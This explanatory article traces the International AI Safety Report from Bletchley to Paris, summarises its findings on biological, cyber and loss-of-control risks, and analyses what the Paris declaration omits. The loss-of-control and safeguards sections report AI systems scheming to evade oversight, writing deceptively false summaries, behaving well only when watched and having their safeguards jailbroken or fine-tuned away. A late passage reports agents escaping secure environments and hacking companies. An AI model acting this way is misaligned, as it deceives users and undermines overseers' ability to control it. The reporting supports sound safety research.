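# The International AI Safety Report at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

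## How the report was commissioned and what the Paris summit was

The *International AI Safety Report* surveys the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and which technical methods might reduce those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the report, and 96 experts contributed to it. The UK government published it on 29 January 2025. The AI Action Summit, the third in a series of international summits on AI, opened in Paris twelve days later.

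Part of the report deals with catastrophic risk, the possibility of very large-scale harm, for example from an AI-aided biological attack or from AI systems that people can no longer control. These findings did not visibly shape what governments discussed and agreed in Paris, since the summit's declaration mentions neither the report nor catastrophic risk. A second full edition of the report came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before the next summit in India.

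### What the countries agreed at Bletchley

The report originated at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) with the EU. They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not. Their agenda began with identifying shared risks and building a common scientific understanding of them.

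The UK announced the report in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a statement it issued as chair of the summit a day after the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration does not mention a report. According to the statement, the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support the development of an international, independent and inclusive report on "frontier AI", the usual term at the time for the most capable general-purpose models. The UK had commissioned Bengio to chair it, with support from a group of academics and advice from an Expert Advisory Panel of members from the participating countries. The UK would also provide the secretariat.

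Bengio's group had a deliberately narrow remit. It was to summarise existing research and identify where more was needed, without doing new research or making policy or regulatory recommendations. It was to publish before the next summit.

Later descriptions of this agreement tend to overstate it slightly. The UK government's press release on the report's publication, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, described the report as "mandated by more than 30 countries". The chair's statement lists 29 countries and the EU, which agreed to support the writing of a report but did not commit to debate it, respond to it or act on it. Kyle (2025), the British technology secretary, also wrote of a mandate in his letter sending the finished report to Parliament, but he described it more exactly as an agreement to support the report's development.

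From the start, the UK government expected the report's findings to support future summits. It said so in *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), the press release that closed the Bletchley meeting, and named South Korea and then France as the next hosts.

### The interim report and Seoul

On 1 February 2024 the UK announced the 32 members of the Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The announcement, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, scheduled initial findings for release before the Korean summit and a second publication to coincide with the talks in France.

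The first of these, the interim report, came out on 17 May 2024 as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the work of 75 experts. South Korea and the UK held the AI Seoul Summit the following week. Leaders met by video on 21 May and ministers met in person on 22 May, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Bengio dates the interim report's delivery to 22 May in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website. The official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit*, identifies the governments attending the ministers' session by their participation in the report.

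In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU noted the interim report by name. They resolved to work together on future evidence-based reports on AI risk and looked forward to the final version "ahead of the AI Action Summit in France". The 27 countries included France and India, the future co-chairs in Paris, but not China.

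The same ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which an AI model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Their examples of severe risk included models helping with chemical or biological weapons and models evading human oversight. These examples cover much of what the report discusses under catastrophic risk.

A smaller group, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, went further on the use of the science. They attached a statement of intent to their *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). In the text published by the Canadian Prime Minister's office, they affirm that they intend to use assessments such as the report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". This is the strongest written statement that governments made about the report before Paris, though "where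 appropriate" gives them wide discretion. The group included France but not India.

The Seoul summit is a fair baseline for the Paris summit because ministers in Seoul had the interim report and named it in their statement five days after it appeared.

### Who wrote the full report, and under what rules

The UK government set out the procedure in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles it published on the day it announced the panel. As chair, Bengio had the final say on the report's scope, writers and content, down to the wording. The panel advised him and was to meet at least twice for each report, comment on drafts and see a near-final version. Bengio and the secretariat would look for consensus among its members, and he would decide if they found none. A member who still disagreed could ask for a note of dissent in a footnote or an appendix.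 The interim report has a section headed "Differing views", but the full report does not.

No government had to approve the text, although the UK named the UN's climate panel as the inspiration for the project. Each government had one nominee on the report's panel. By January 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had joined the 30 countries, the EU and the UN, bringing the panel to 33 members. Some were academics and others were officials. India chose Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, France chose Guillaume Avrin of its national coordination office for AI, and the United States chose an official of its Department of Commerce. Under the rules, the nominees of France and India, the co-chairs of the Paris summit, were due to see the report before the public did.

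Besides the panel, the report had a writing group and senior advisers. Sören Mindermann of Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, was the scientific lead, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was the lead writer. The advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of such warnings. The contributors state that they continue to disagree on questions "minor and major". The secretariat consisted of eight named staff at the UK's AI Safety Institute and two at Mila.

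Bengio and his colleagues write that the experts who wrote the report "collectively had full discretion over its content". Officials on the panel had the right to comment on drafts, however, and 14 companies reviewed the text, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Yi Zeng, whom China had nominated, said he was pleased to find his major suggestions in the interim report, according to the UK government's press release for that edition, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight in first ever independent, international scientific report*. The UK government's official publication page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), therefore overstates the report's independence, taken literally, when it rules out any industry or government influence over the content. But the rules let Bengio reject any comment, which is a good deal of independence for a document that is under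 British Crown copyright and carries a British ministry's serial number. The report also includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of Bengio or of any government that supported it.

The ban on recommendations carried over from the Bletchley statement to the rules and the finished text. This makes the report's influence harder to trace, because the Paris summit had no list of proposals to accept or reject. A government could praise the whole report and take no action without contradicting it.

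The report and the summit both came somewhat later than planned. Under the rules, the second publication was due in the last quarter of 2024, and at Bletchley the UK had expected the French summit about a year later, also in late 2024. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and both the report's publication and the summit followed in early 2025. Governments that had not followed the drafts had twelve days to read more than 200 pages before the summit opened.

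### The summit in Paris

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was much larger than the Bletchley summit. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* announced almost 100 countries and over a thousand representatives of companies and civil society. The summit's declaration, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), puts the number of countries at over 100.

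The summit's name also dropped the word "safety". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interprets this as the most significant change from the two earlier meetings, which had focused exclusively on safety. According to CSIS, the hosts used "action" to mean getting people and firms to adopt AI, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism.

Macron's special envoy, Anne Bouverot, led the preparations. Under her, five envoys each ran a work track:

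- public interest AI
- the future of work
- innovation and culture
- trust in AI
- global governance of AI

More than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part in the summit's working groups from the summer of 2024 on. India was a member of all five groups and co-chaired the one on governance. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three objectives for the summit, of which only the first mentions safety: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI; AI that does less damage to the environment; and effective and inclusive global governance.

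The report belonged under the summit's trust in AI track, whose envoy was Guillaume Poupard. On the press kit's page about that track, the French government describes the whole summit as focused on three public goods: science, solutions and standards. It credits Bletchley with starting the effort towards "a solid scientific consensus on artificial intelligence" and says the time has come for technical solutions and common standards. The page does not name the report, but the description fits it better than anything else that came out of Bletchley. This suggests that the French plan treated the science as groundwork and put the summit's own effort into solutions and standards. The government also promises work on cyber security and on serious risks from malicious use, as well as a review of AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. The page does not mention loss of control, the other large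 part of the report's coverage of catastrophic risk.

The summit concluded a week of events that began with a scientific conference, "AI, Science and Society", at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris on 6 and 7 February, followed by a weekend of cultural events. On 10 February, a forum of conferences and round tables for governments, companies, researchers, artists and journalists took place at the Grand Palais. That evening, Macron hosted a dinner for his counterparts and a few leading figures in AI. The heads of state and government held their plenary session on 11 February, with invited guests from business, civil society and international organisations. Entrepreneurs and investors gathered the same day for a Business Day at Station F, a start-up campus. Third parties held side events across the city, including more than 100 on the last day, according to the Foreign Ministry.

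The summit's programme was broad enough that "presented at the Paris summit" could describe a talk to researchers on a campus outside the city or a speech to heads of government in the Grand Palais.

### What people expected of the report in Paris

The UK said in the title of its press release that the report was "to inform discussions" at the summit. In the same release, it called the report the future "global handbook on AI safety", and Bengio described it as a common basis for policymakers to understand the risks of general-purpose AI and how to reduce them.

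The French government, which hosted the summit, also linked the report to it in print twelve days before the summit began. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, wrote a foreword to the report with Peter Kyle. In it, the two ministers say that the report "lays the foundation for important discussions" at the summit and that there will be no adoption of AI without safety. In the UK press release, Chappaz also asked for the work to continue in the long term.

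*Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025), published on 31 January by the Future of Life Institute, a non-governmental organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, listed the report among the summit's expected deliverables. The others were a foundation to supply developing countries with open-source AI tools, with 2.5 billion euros over five years, a set of 35 "convergence challenges" to show what AI can do in fields such as health, and a multilateral agreement on AI's environmental impact. The report was already public, so Bello expected only that it would be presented in Paris. She also expected the scientific days on 6 and 7 February to give diplomats an overview that later discussions could build on.

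Both governments and campaigners described the report's role modestly, using the verbs "inform" and "present". Nobody in these texts promised the report a session with the leaders or a mention in the declaration. But ministers in Seoul had mentioned the interim report in their statement, so a reader of the foreword could reasonably have expected the full version to receive at least as much recognition.

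### Timeline

- **1–2 November 2023:** The Bletchley summit takes place. On the second day the UK announces the report, with Bengio as chair.
- **1 February 2024:** The UK publishes the rules for the report and the names of the advisory panel.
- **17 May 2024:** The interim report comes out.
- **21–22 May 2024:** Governments meet at the AI Seoul Summit, and ministers note the interim report in their statement.
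- **5 December 2024:** The writers finish the full report.
- **29 January 2025:** The UK publishes it.
- **6 February 2025:** The Paris week opens with the scientific conference.
- **10 February 2025:** The forum takes place at the Grand Palais.
- **11 February 2025:** Leaders hold their plenary session, and the summit issues its declaration.

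## What the report said about catastrophic risk

The full report has no chapter on catastrophic risk as such. Bengio and his colleagues sorted the risks of general-purpose AI by where the harm comes from, which gave them three classes:

- malicious use, where people use AI to cause harm on purpose
- malfunctions, where AI causes harm that nobody intended
- systemic risks, which arise from the widespread use of AI more than from what any one model can do

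Each class mixes familiar harms with more extreme ones. Malicious use covers fake pornography and voice scams, but also cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include wrong medical advice and biased answers, but also loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The systemic risks are mostly slower: lost jobs, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, energy use, privacy and copyright. (EU law uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for the risks of especially high-impact models.)

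Three of the thirteen chapters on individual risks cover the main catastrophic risks, and these chapters fill about a quarter of the pages on risk. The International AI Safety Report also mentions that market concentration could lead to catastrophe. If banks and hospitals all rely on the same few AI systems, one flaw could affect them all at once.

The report also distinguishes well-established harms, such as scams and bias, from risks for which evidence is only gradually emerging, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attack, loss of control and mass job losses. Some experts thought the risks in the second group were decades away, while others thought AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years, and the report doesn't settle the disagreement. A government could also use the report in Paris without discussing catastrophic risk, since it has separate chapters on jobs and the environment,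 which were both on the summit's agenda.

### Biological and chemical attack

Biological weapons had already dominated discussion of catastrophic risk at the earlier summits. The International AI Safety Report says this is because the information is widely available and the materials are relatively easy to get. It rates the risk of AI spreading nuclear weapons as lower because nuclear material is so hard to obtain.

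The International AI Safety Report describes two dangers. AI could help novices, meaning people with a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant subject, make existing weapons, and it could help experts design more harmful ones. In both cases the attacker has to plan the work, acquire materials, build and test the weapon, produce it in quantity and release it. AI could in principle help at every stage, but most of the evidence on chatbots concerned planning.

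The evidence on biological risk had changed quickly. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, answered 60–75% of questions relevant to biological weapons correctly, but tests of several models from that period found no significant improvement over plans that people made with the internet alone. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem in steps before answering. In OpenAI's tests, evaluators rated o1's plans above those of experts with a PhD 72% of the time, and the plans had details that the evaluators couldn't find online. They preferred its laboratory instructions to those of PhDs 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4. On questions about releasing a biological weapon, o1 scored 80%, compared with 15% for a model OpenAI had released four months earlier. OpenAI raised the biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium".

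The danger from experts has more to do with AI trained on biological and chemical data. During 2024, the accuracy of the best models at predicting how proteins bind to small molecules, which matters for both medicines and chemical weapons, rose from 42% to 90%. Another tool predicted 66% of the coronavirus variants that later became dominant, compared with 17% for earlier models. Vaccine makers could use such a tool to prepare for a new variant, but an attacker could use it to design a virus that evades immunity. This overlap makes these tools hard to restrict, and many were free to download.

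The report says the real-world effect of all this on the chance of an attack "remains unclear", and its evidence has large gaps. A novice with a good plan still needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and even state weapons programmes have failed at mass production and dispersal. OpenAI did not test whether o1 helped novices, and nobody had published a test of how well novices do laboratory work with a chatbot's help. The report calls the credibility of this risk "an area of substantial debate". Some of these gaps will be hard to close, because treaties limit what researchers can test and governments keep much of the relevant research secret.

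Most of the striking numbers on chatbots also come from OpenAI's tests of its own model. The report warns elsewhere that economic incentives may bias what companies find out about their own systems, but here OpenAI rated its product as more dangerous than before, which presumably went against its commercial interests. The numbers are good evidence that models' knowledge of biological weapons had increased greatly, but little evidence of how many more people could actually make one. The report concluded that large-scale risks from models in the near future were "increasingly hard to rule out".

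### Cyberattack

The writers were calmer about cyberattacks, and described the risk as growing but currently limited.

AI had become much better at finding flaws in software. o1 found 79% of the vulnerabilities without human help, compared with 21% for its predecessor, on tasks from a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and its health counterpart. Google's system Big Sleep found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the discovery led to a fix. Hacking groups working for governments had reportedly started to use AI for tasks such as translating technical papers, studying published vulnerabilities and correcting scripts.

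Breaking into a live network is harder than finding flaws in code. The attacker usually can't see how the target works, has to try one approach after another, and can fail because of a single wrong character. No published AI system had broken into a real network by itself. In one set of hacking puzzles, models without guidance couldn't solve any that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. In another study, the best models, or pairs of models advising each other, did about as well as people with around 35 minutes per task. OpenAI rated o1 as "low" risk for cyberattacks and "medium" risk for biology.

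These scores could overstate or understate a model's ability. Many of the puzzles come from public websites, so they or their solutions may have been in the model's training data. The tests also count a near miss as a failure, even where a human hacker could easily complete the remaining steps.

The International AI Safety Report expressed more uncertainty than disagreement about AI-enabled cyberattacks. Defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find flaws and repair them. The report said AI was likely to give attackers the advantage only if it automated the tasks of attack but not the matching tasks of defence, or if attackers had access to the best AI and some defenders did not. The second condition is quite plausible for hospitals, which have little money for security, and for electricity substations, whose operators are cautious about new technology. The report described the risk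 as at least partly manageable in principle, but said AI was improving too fast for anyone to rule out large-scale attacks in the near term.

### Loss of control

The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that loss of control is a hypothetical risk. Its chapter on the subject mentions a passive form, in which people hand over important decisions to AI and gradually stop checking them, perhaps because competitors are doing the same. But it concentrates on the active form, in which an AI system itself undermines human control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down.

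For humans to lose control of an AI system, the system would have to be able to undermine their control and also use that ability. The International AI Safety Report describes broad agreement that AI at the time was not capable enough. It lists ten capabilities that might matter in combination, including deception, hacking, self-replication and the ability to recognise a test. OpenAI tested o1 for all of them, or had others do so, and found rudimentary versions of several. One outside organisation reported that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", or pursuing a goal by evading human oversight. The report calls the progress since the interim report modest, and says that experts don't know which combination of capabilities would be enough.

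An AI system might use such capabilities against people because someone told it to. Most of the concern, however, is about misalignment, where a system tends to act against the intentions of its developers and users. The International AI Safety Report explains two ways in which training can produce misalignment.

One is faulty feedback. In one experiment, people who had too little time for the task rated an AI system's summaries of texts. The system learned to write convincing but increasingly false summaries, with invented quotations that the raters believed were real.

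A system can also draw the wrong lesson from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game, but the coin always appeared in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old place. A more capable system might learn to behave well only while someone is watching. Some experiments suggest that standard safety techniques can't easily detect and remove this kind of deception, but researchers had mainly studied it in artificial settings.

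There is also a theoretical argument that a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to escape oversight, because an overseer might interfere with that goal, whatever it is. For example, even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off. Mathematical models support this reasoning, but the report points out that some of the main ones wrongly assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in any possible way. It is also unclear whether existing AI systems have "goals" in the sense the models require.

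Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because it could be so severe. The International AI Safety Report called its probability "particularly contested" compared with that of other risks, and gave no figure of its own. It said that if progress was extremely rapid, nobody could rule out AI gaining the necessary capabilities within several years, but that this was unlikely if progress was slower.

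The International AI Safety Report said that some experts thought loss of control over AI could end in human extinction, but that researchers had described only in general terms how this might happen. It noted that computer viruses have long spread beyond anyone's control without bringing down the internet.

This makes the chapter easy to quote selectively. A minister who wanted to dismiss the risk could accurately cite the agreement that existing systems did not pose it, and one who wanted to act on it could just as accurately cite the experts who feared extinction.

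### What safeguards could and could not do

The report's findings on safeguards are firmer than its findings on any of the three risks, and they apply to all three. Developers train a model on data and do not program its behaviour line by line, so they cannot explain why it gives a particular answer. Computer scientists therefore can't guarantee that a system will never do a particular thing.

Testing only partly makes up for this. Most tests are spot checks of how a model behaves in certain situations, and they often miss problems. Users found ways around o1's safeguards within days of its release. In an experiment with an older model, GPT-3.5, further training on just ten harmful examples undid its safeguards. Developers had made some progress, for example by training models on inputs designed to make them fail, but no method could reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs.

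Models that anyone can download pose an additional difficulty because their developers can't recall them or make sure that every copy is fixed. The file for one of the largest fits on a USB stick. The report also describes the benefits of such models, including for safety research, and says decisions should depend on how much risk a release adds beyond what people can already do by other means.

Some of the obstacles are economic. A company that skimps on testing may get ahead of its rivals, and competing governments may also neglect safety. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that this reasoning is based on economic theory and other industries, such as early commercial aviation, and not on direct studies of AI companies.

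### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI can improve suddenly, so a government may have to decide about a risk before it has much evidence. If it acts early, its measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If it waits for better evidence, the risk may arrive before society has prepared, when it may be too late to reduce it.

The International AI Safety Report uses cheating with AI in schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year, as its example of a sudden risk. This is a mild example because institutions can recover from it, whereas they might not recover from a pandemic that somebody started with AI's help.

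The International AI Safety Report describes two ways to ease the dilemma. A company or government can decide in advance that certain evidence will trigger certain measures, such as stronger security once a model can help a novice make a weapon. Or it can require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, as regulators do in aviation. Both approaches depend on good tests, but the report found the existing tests inadequate.

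The International AI Safety Report calls the choice between acting early and waiting for clearer evidence a trade-off, and doesn't say which way governments should lean. But its description isn't quite even, because the downsides of acting early are wasted or ineffective measures, while those of waiting include harm that nobody can then prevent. On loss of control, the report goes further and says that waiting for clear evidence might not leave enough time if progress is extremely rapid and deceptive systems are common. A sceptic could answer that the downsides of early action look small here partly because the report leaves out the benefits of AI, which such action might delay. The report acknowledges that policymakers have to weigh those benefits as well.

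The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, described the same dilemma in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### The note on o3

The dilemma also affected the report itself. The report covers evidence published up to 5 December 2024. Between then and publication, OpenAI shared early results from a new model, o3, and Bengio added a two-page note about them at the front.

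According to the note, o3 did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, scientific reasoning and abstract reasoning. It beat many, but not all, human experts on some of these tests. It also made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including Bengio, had thought out of reach until recently.

The report had said that progress over the coming months and years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, and much of what it said about loss of control depended on the pace. Bengio took o3's results as evidence that the pace might stay high or even increase. OpenAI had achieved them partly by letting the model do more computation on each problem, which suggested a way past some earlier limits. This made o3 expensive to run, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown with its R1 model that researchers could bring such costs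 down.

Bengio told readers to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the writers assessed the risks, and footnotes in the chapters on cyberattacks and biological weapons refer back to his note. Nobody outside OpenAI knew much about what o3 could do in practice, and he wrote that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. He added that o3's abilities could also help to protect against misuse. A government reading the report in late January 2025 thus knew that the main text was already somewhat out of date and understated what AI could do.

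The evidence on all three risks has since become more serious. In the second report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described companies that had added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. They also described hackers using AI in real attacks and models that more often recognised when they were being tested. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that by August 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

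### What a government could take from the report

Before the Paris summit, the International AI Safety Report gave governments a description of the risks, the evidence for each, and the weaknesses of the available safeguards, but it did not rank the risks. It did not state whether biological attack was a greater danger than loss of control, or whether either mattered more than bias or job losses. It listed the difficulty of setting priorities as one of the main problems for policymakers.

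The report did not propose a threshold for catastrophic risk, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready by the Paris summit. It describes the kinds of threshold that people were considering. Some companies had promised to take certain precautions once a model showed certain capabilities. Governments could also use the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Nuclear regulators set numerical limits on the estimated probability of an accident, but the report says that AI risks were still too hard to quantify for this to be common practice in AI. It lists "What are sensible risk thresholds to trigger mitigations?" among the questions for further research.

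The International AI Safety Report also kept to its rule against recommending policies, with one mild exception. Its conclusion calls it urgent for countries to seek agreement with each other and to invest in studying and addressing the risks. It doesn't specify what countries should agree on, but a summit could have endorsed the statement without committing anyone to a particular law.

The same is true of several of the findings. The following five are simple enough for a summit text, and a government could have accepted all of them without taking a side on how likely a catastrophe is:

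1. General-purpose AI is lowering some of the barriers to making biological and chemical weapons, although its effect in practice is unclear.
2. AI is getting better at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.
3. Existing AI systems cannot escape human control, but experts disagree about whether systems in the next several years could.
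4. No existing test or safeguard can guarantee that a general-purpose AI system will not behave dangerously.
5. Governments may have to decide about these risks before the evidence is complete, because waiting for it could leave them unprepared.

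## What the summit declaration says, and what it leaves out

The declaration, the main text that governments agreed on in Paris, has six numbered paragraphs and fills about two pages. None of the paragraphs names the International AI Safety Report, and the word "risks" appears once, in a sentence about information integrity.

The text is officially a "statement" and is not binding. The copy on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. The AI Action Summit's copy, which the French presidency issued on 11 February, lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, but adds organisations such as the UN, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. This is partly why published counts of signatories differ.

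### The six paragraphs

In paragraph 1, the signatories describe the rapid development of AI as "a major paradigm shift" and base their actions on three principles: science, solutions and policy standards. France had explained these principles to other EU governments in a November 2024 plan, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2024). The plan's examples of science were studies of how AI affects work and children's development, so "science" here does not mainly mean the science of AI risk.

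The declaration first mentions safety in paragraph 2, as one item in a list. The signatories want AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and they stress the need to reduce inequalities and help developing countries build their own AI capacity. They don't say what might make an AI system unsafe.

Paragraph 3, the longest, begins by acknowledging existing international work on AI. The signatories name resolutions of the UN General Assembly, the Global Digital Compact (a 2024 UN agreement), UNESCO's recommendation on ethics, the African Union's strategy, and the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. The report would have fitted on this list, although a drafter could object that everything else on it comes from an international organisation or a standing group of governments.

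The rest of paragraph 3 sets out priorities and actions. Nine countries had founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories on AI and jobs. The report has chapters on both energy and jobs, but the signatories didn't mention its evidence when they promised to collect more.

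In paragraph 4, on governance, the signatories call for a "global reflection" on a long list of questions, including safety, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. They also reaffirm their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, both under the UN. The panel, which did not exist yet, is the closest they come to recognising a scientific assessment of AI, and it is separate from the International AI Safety Report. The paragraph ends with a promise to align governance efforts and avoid duplication. The promise is about governance in general, and the signatories don't suggest merging or closing anything, though a suspicious reader could take it as a hint that one scientific body is enough.

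Paragraph 5, the one on safety, is only three sentences long. The signatories state that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to international cooperation on AI safety and note the voluntary commitments launched there, chiefly AI companies' promises in Seoul to develop safety frameworks. They also promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency.

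The omission is most noticeable in paragraph 5, where the signatories mention the companies' promises but not the report, although both came out of Bletchley and Seoul. The summit's trust track was meant to build on "an objective scientific consensus on safety and security issues", according to *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Paragraph 5 does not mention the aim of reaching such a consensus either.

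The signatories commended the two earlier summits. This is at most indirect praise for the report, because it would apply equally to everything else that came out of those summits.

The signatories named only one risk, the threat to information integrity, and did little more than mention it. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomed the reference but pointed out that it came with no concrete measures.

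Paragraph 6 lists upcoming meetings, including a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand and the World AI Conference. In Seoul, ministers had looked forward to the next version of the report. The Paris signatories did not mention a next edition, but their list is not complete, since they did not mention the next summit, in India, either.

### The findings in the three summit texts

Governments can use a report's findings without naming it, so the table below shows whether the five findings that would have suited a summit text appear in the declaration in any form. It also compares the declaration with the Bletchley and Seoul texts, which governments agreed before the full report existed. The Seoul column combines the ministers' statement with the leaders' statement of intent.

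| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lowers some barriers to biological and chemical weapons | Particular concern about risks in biotechnology | Severe risk if a model could help non-state actors develop or use such weapons | Nothing |
| AI is getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws | Particular concern about risks in cyber security | Not one of the examples of severe risk | Nothing beyond the word "secure" |
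| Experts disagree about whether future systems could escape human control | Risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Severe risk if a model could evade human oversight | Nothing |
| No test or safeguard can guarantee safe behaviour | Models' capabilities are not fully understood; developers should test for safety | Plans to exchange tests or create them jointly | A promise to continue work on transparency |
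| Governments may have to decide before the evidence is complete | Understanding and addressing the risks is especially urgent | Plans to define thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | AI's rapid development is "a major paradigm shift" |
| Very large-scale harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Risks that would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations" | Nothing |
| The report | Not mentioned; the UK announced it the next day | Interim report noted by name, final version awaited | Not mentioned |

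The Paris column is empty for all three main catastrophic risks. For the findings about tests and acting on incomplete evidence, the table gives the nearest wording in the declaration, but neither phrase really expresses the finding. For example, transparency can help people check a model, but promising to work on it is not the same as saying that existing checks are inadequate.

The older texts don't fully match the report either. At Bletchley, governments expressed concern about biotechnology without specifying what AI might contribute to an attack. In Seoul, the ministers were more exact, and their plan for thresholds comes close to one of the report's two ways of easing the evidence dilemma. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the Seoul leaders also planned to monitor AI harms and share information about models'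 capabilities and limitations. Across the two summits, governments had already agreed on wording for a version of almost everything on the list.

Of the 27 countries whose ministers agreed the statement at the AI Seoul Summit, 21 also signed the Paris declaration nine months later. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the United States did not. The ministers had noted the interim report by name in Seoul, but the Paris declaration didn't mention the full report. The 21 countries neither withdrew nor repeated what they had agreed in Seoul.

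The declaration may omit catastrophic risk for innocent reasons. The Bletchley summit was about safety, while the Paris summit had to cover five subjects in a short text. That could well explain a brief treatment of catastrophic risk, but it is a weaker explanation for leaving the subject out entirely, since the text mentions linguistic diversity and four forthcoming conferences.

A footnote limits the declaration to civil uses of AI. It describes this as the approach of the previous summits, which dealt with biotechnology and with weapons in the hands of non-state actors. The limit therefore concerns what armed forces do with AI, and the declaration could still have mentioned terrorists who use chatbots. The limit also has no bearing on loss of control.

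Critics and supporters of the declaration largely agreed that the omission was real, but disagreed about whether it was good. Stuart Russell, one of the report's senior advisers, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the declaration's move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats, although they thought the summit as a whole had missed an opportunity. A more enthusiastic defence from the trade platform eTrade for all presents the modest title "statement" as a deliberate choice and praises the turn from speculative long-term risks to immediate ones.

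The declaration therefore shows that the summit did not formally recognize the report. It also shows that the signatories did not collectively adopt the report's main findings on catastrophic risk, even in paraphrase. A government that wants to cite an international endorsement of the report must rely on the Seoul texts, which concern the interim version and what was to follow it.

Negotiators may have used the report even if the declaration's text doesn't show it. Declarations rarely cite sources, and an official could have read the chapters on energy or jobs and used them to argue for an observatory. France had an official on the report's advisory panel, so its negotiators could have learned of the findings that way. But the dates make a large influence unlikely. France's plan of November 2024, published before the full report was finished, already included studies of AI and work, and better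 information on AI's environmental effects. The interim report might have inspired some of this, but France did not mention it in the plan.

### When the text was written

Diplomats usually settle most of a summit text before the leaders arrive. According to Worldcrunch, only the few passages that negotiators have not agreed on remain in brackets when a summit begins.

The Bletchley summit followed this pattern. Two weeks before it, Fortune (2023) reported that the UK wanted other countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", and had sent attendees a draft that raised particular concerns about cyber security and biotechnology. All of these points remained in the Bletchley Declaration. The host's draft evidently matters a great deal, because other governments mostly amend the text they are given.

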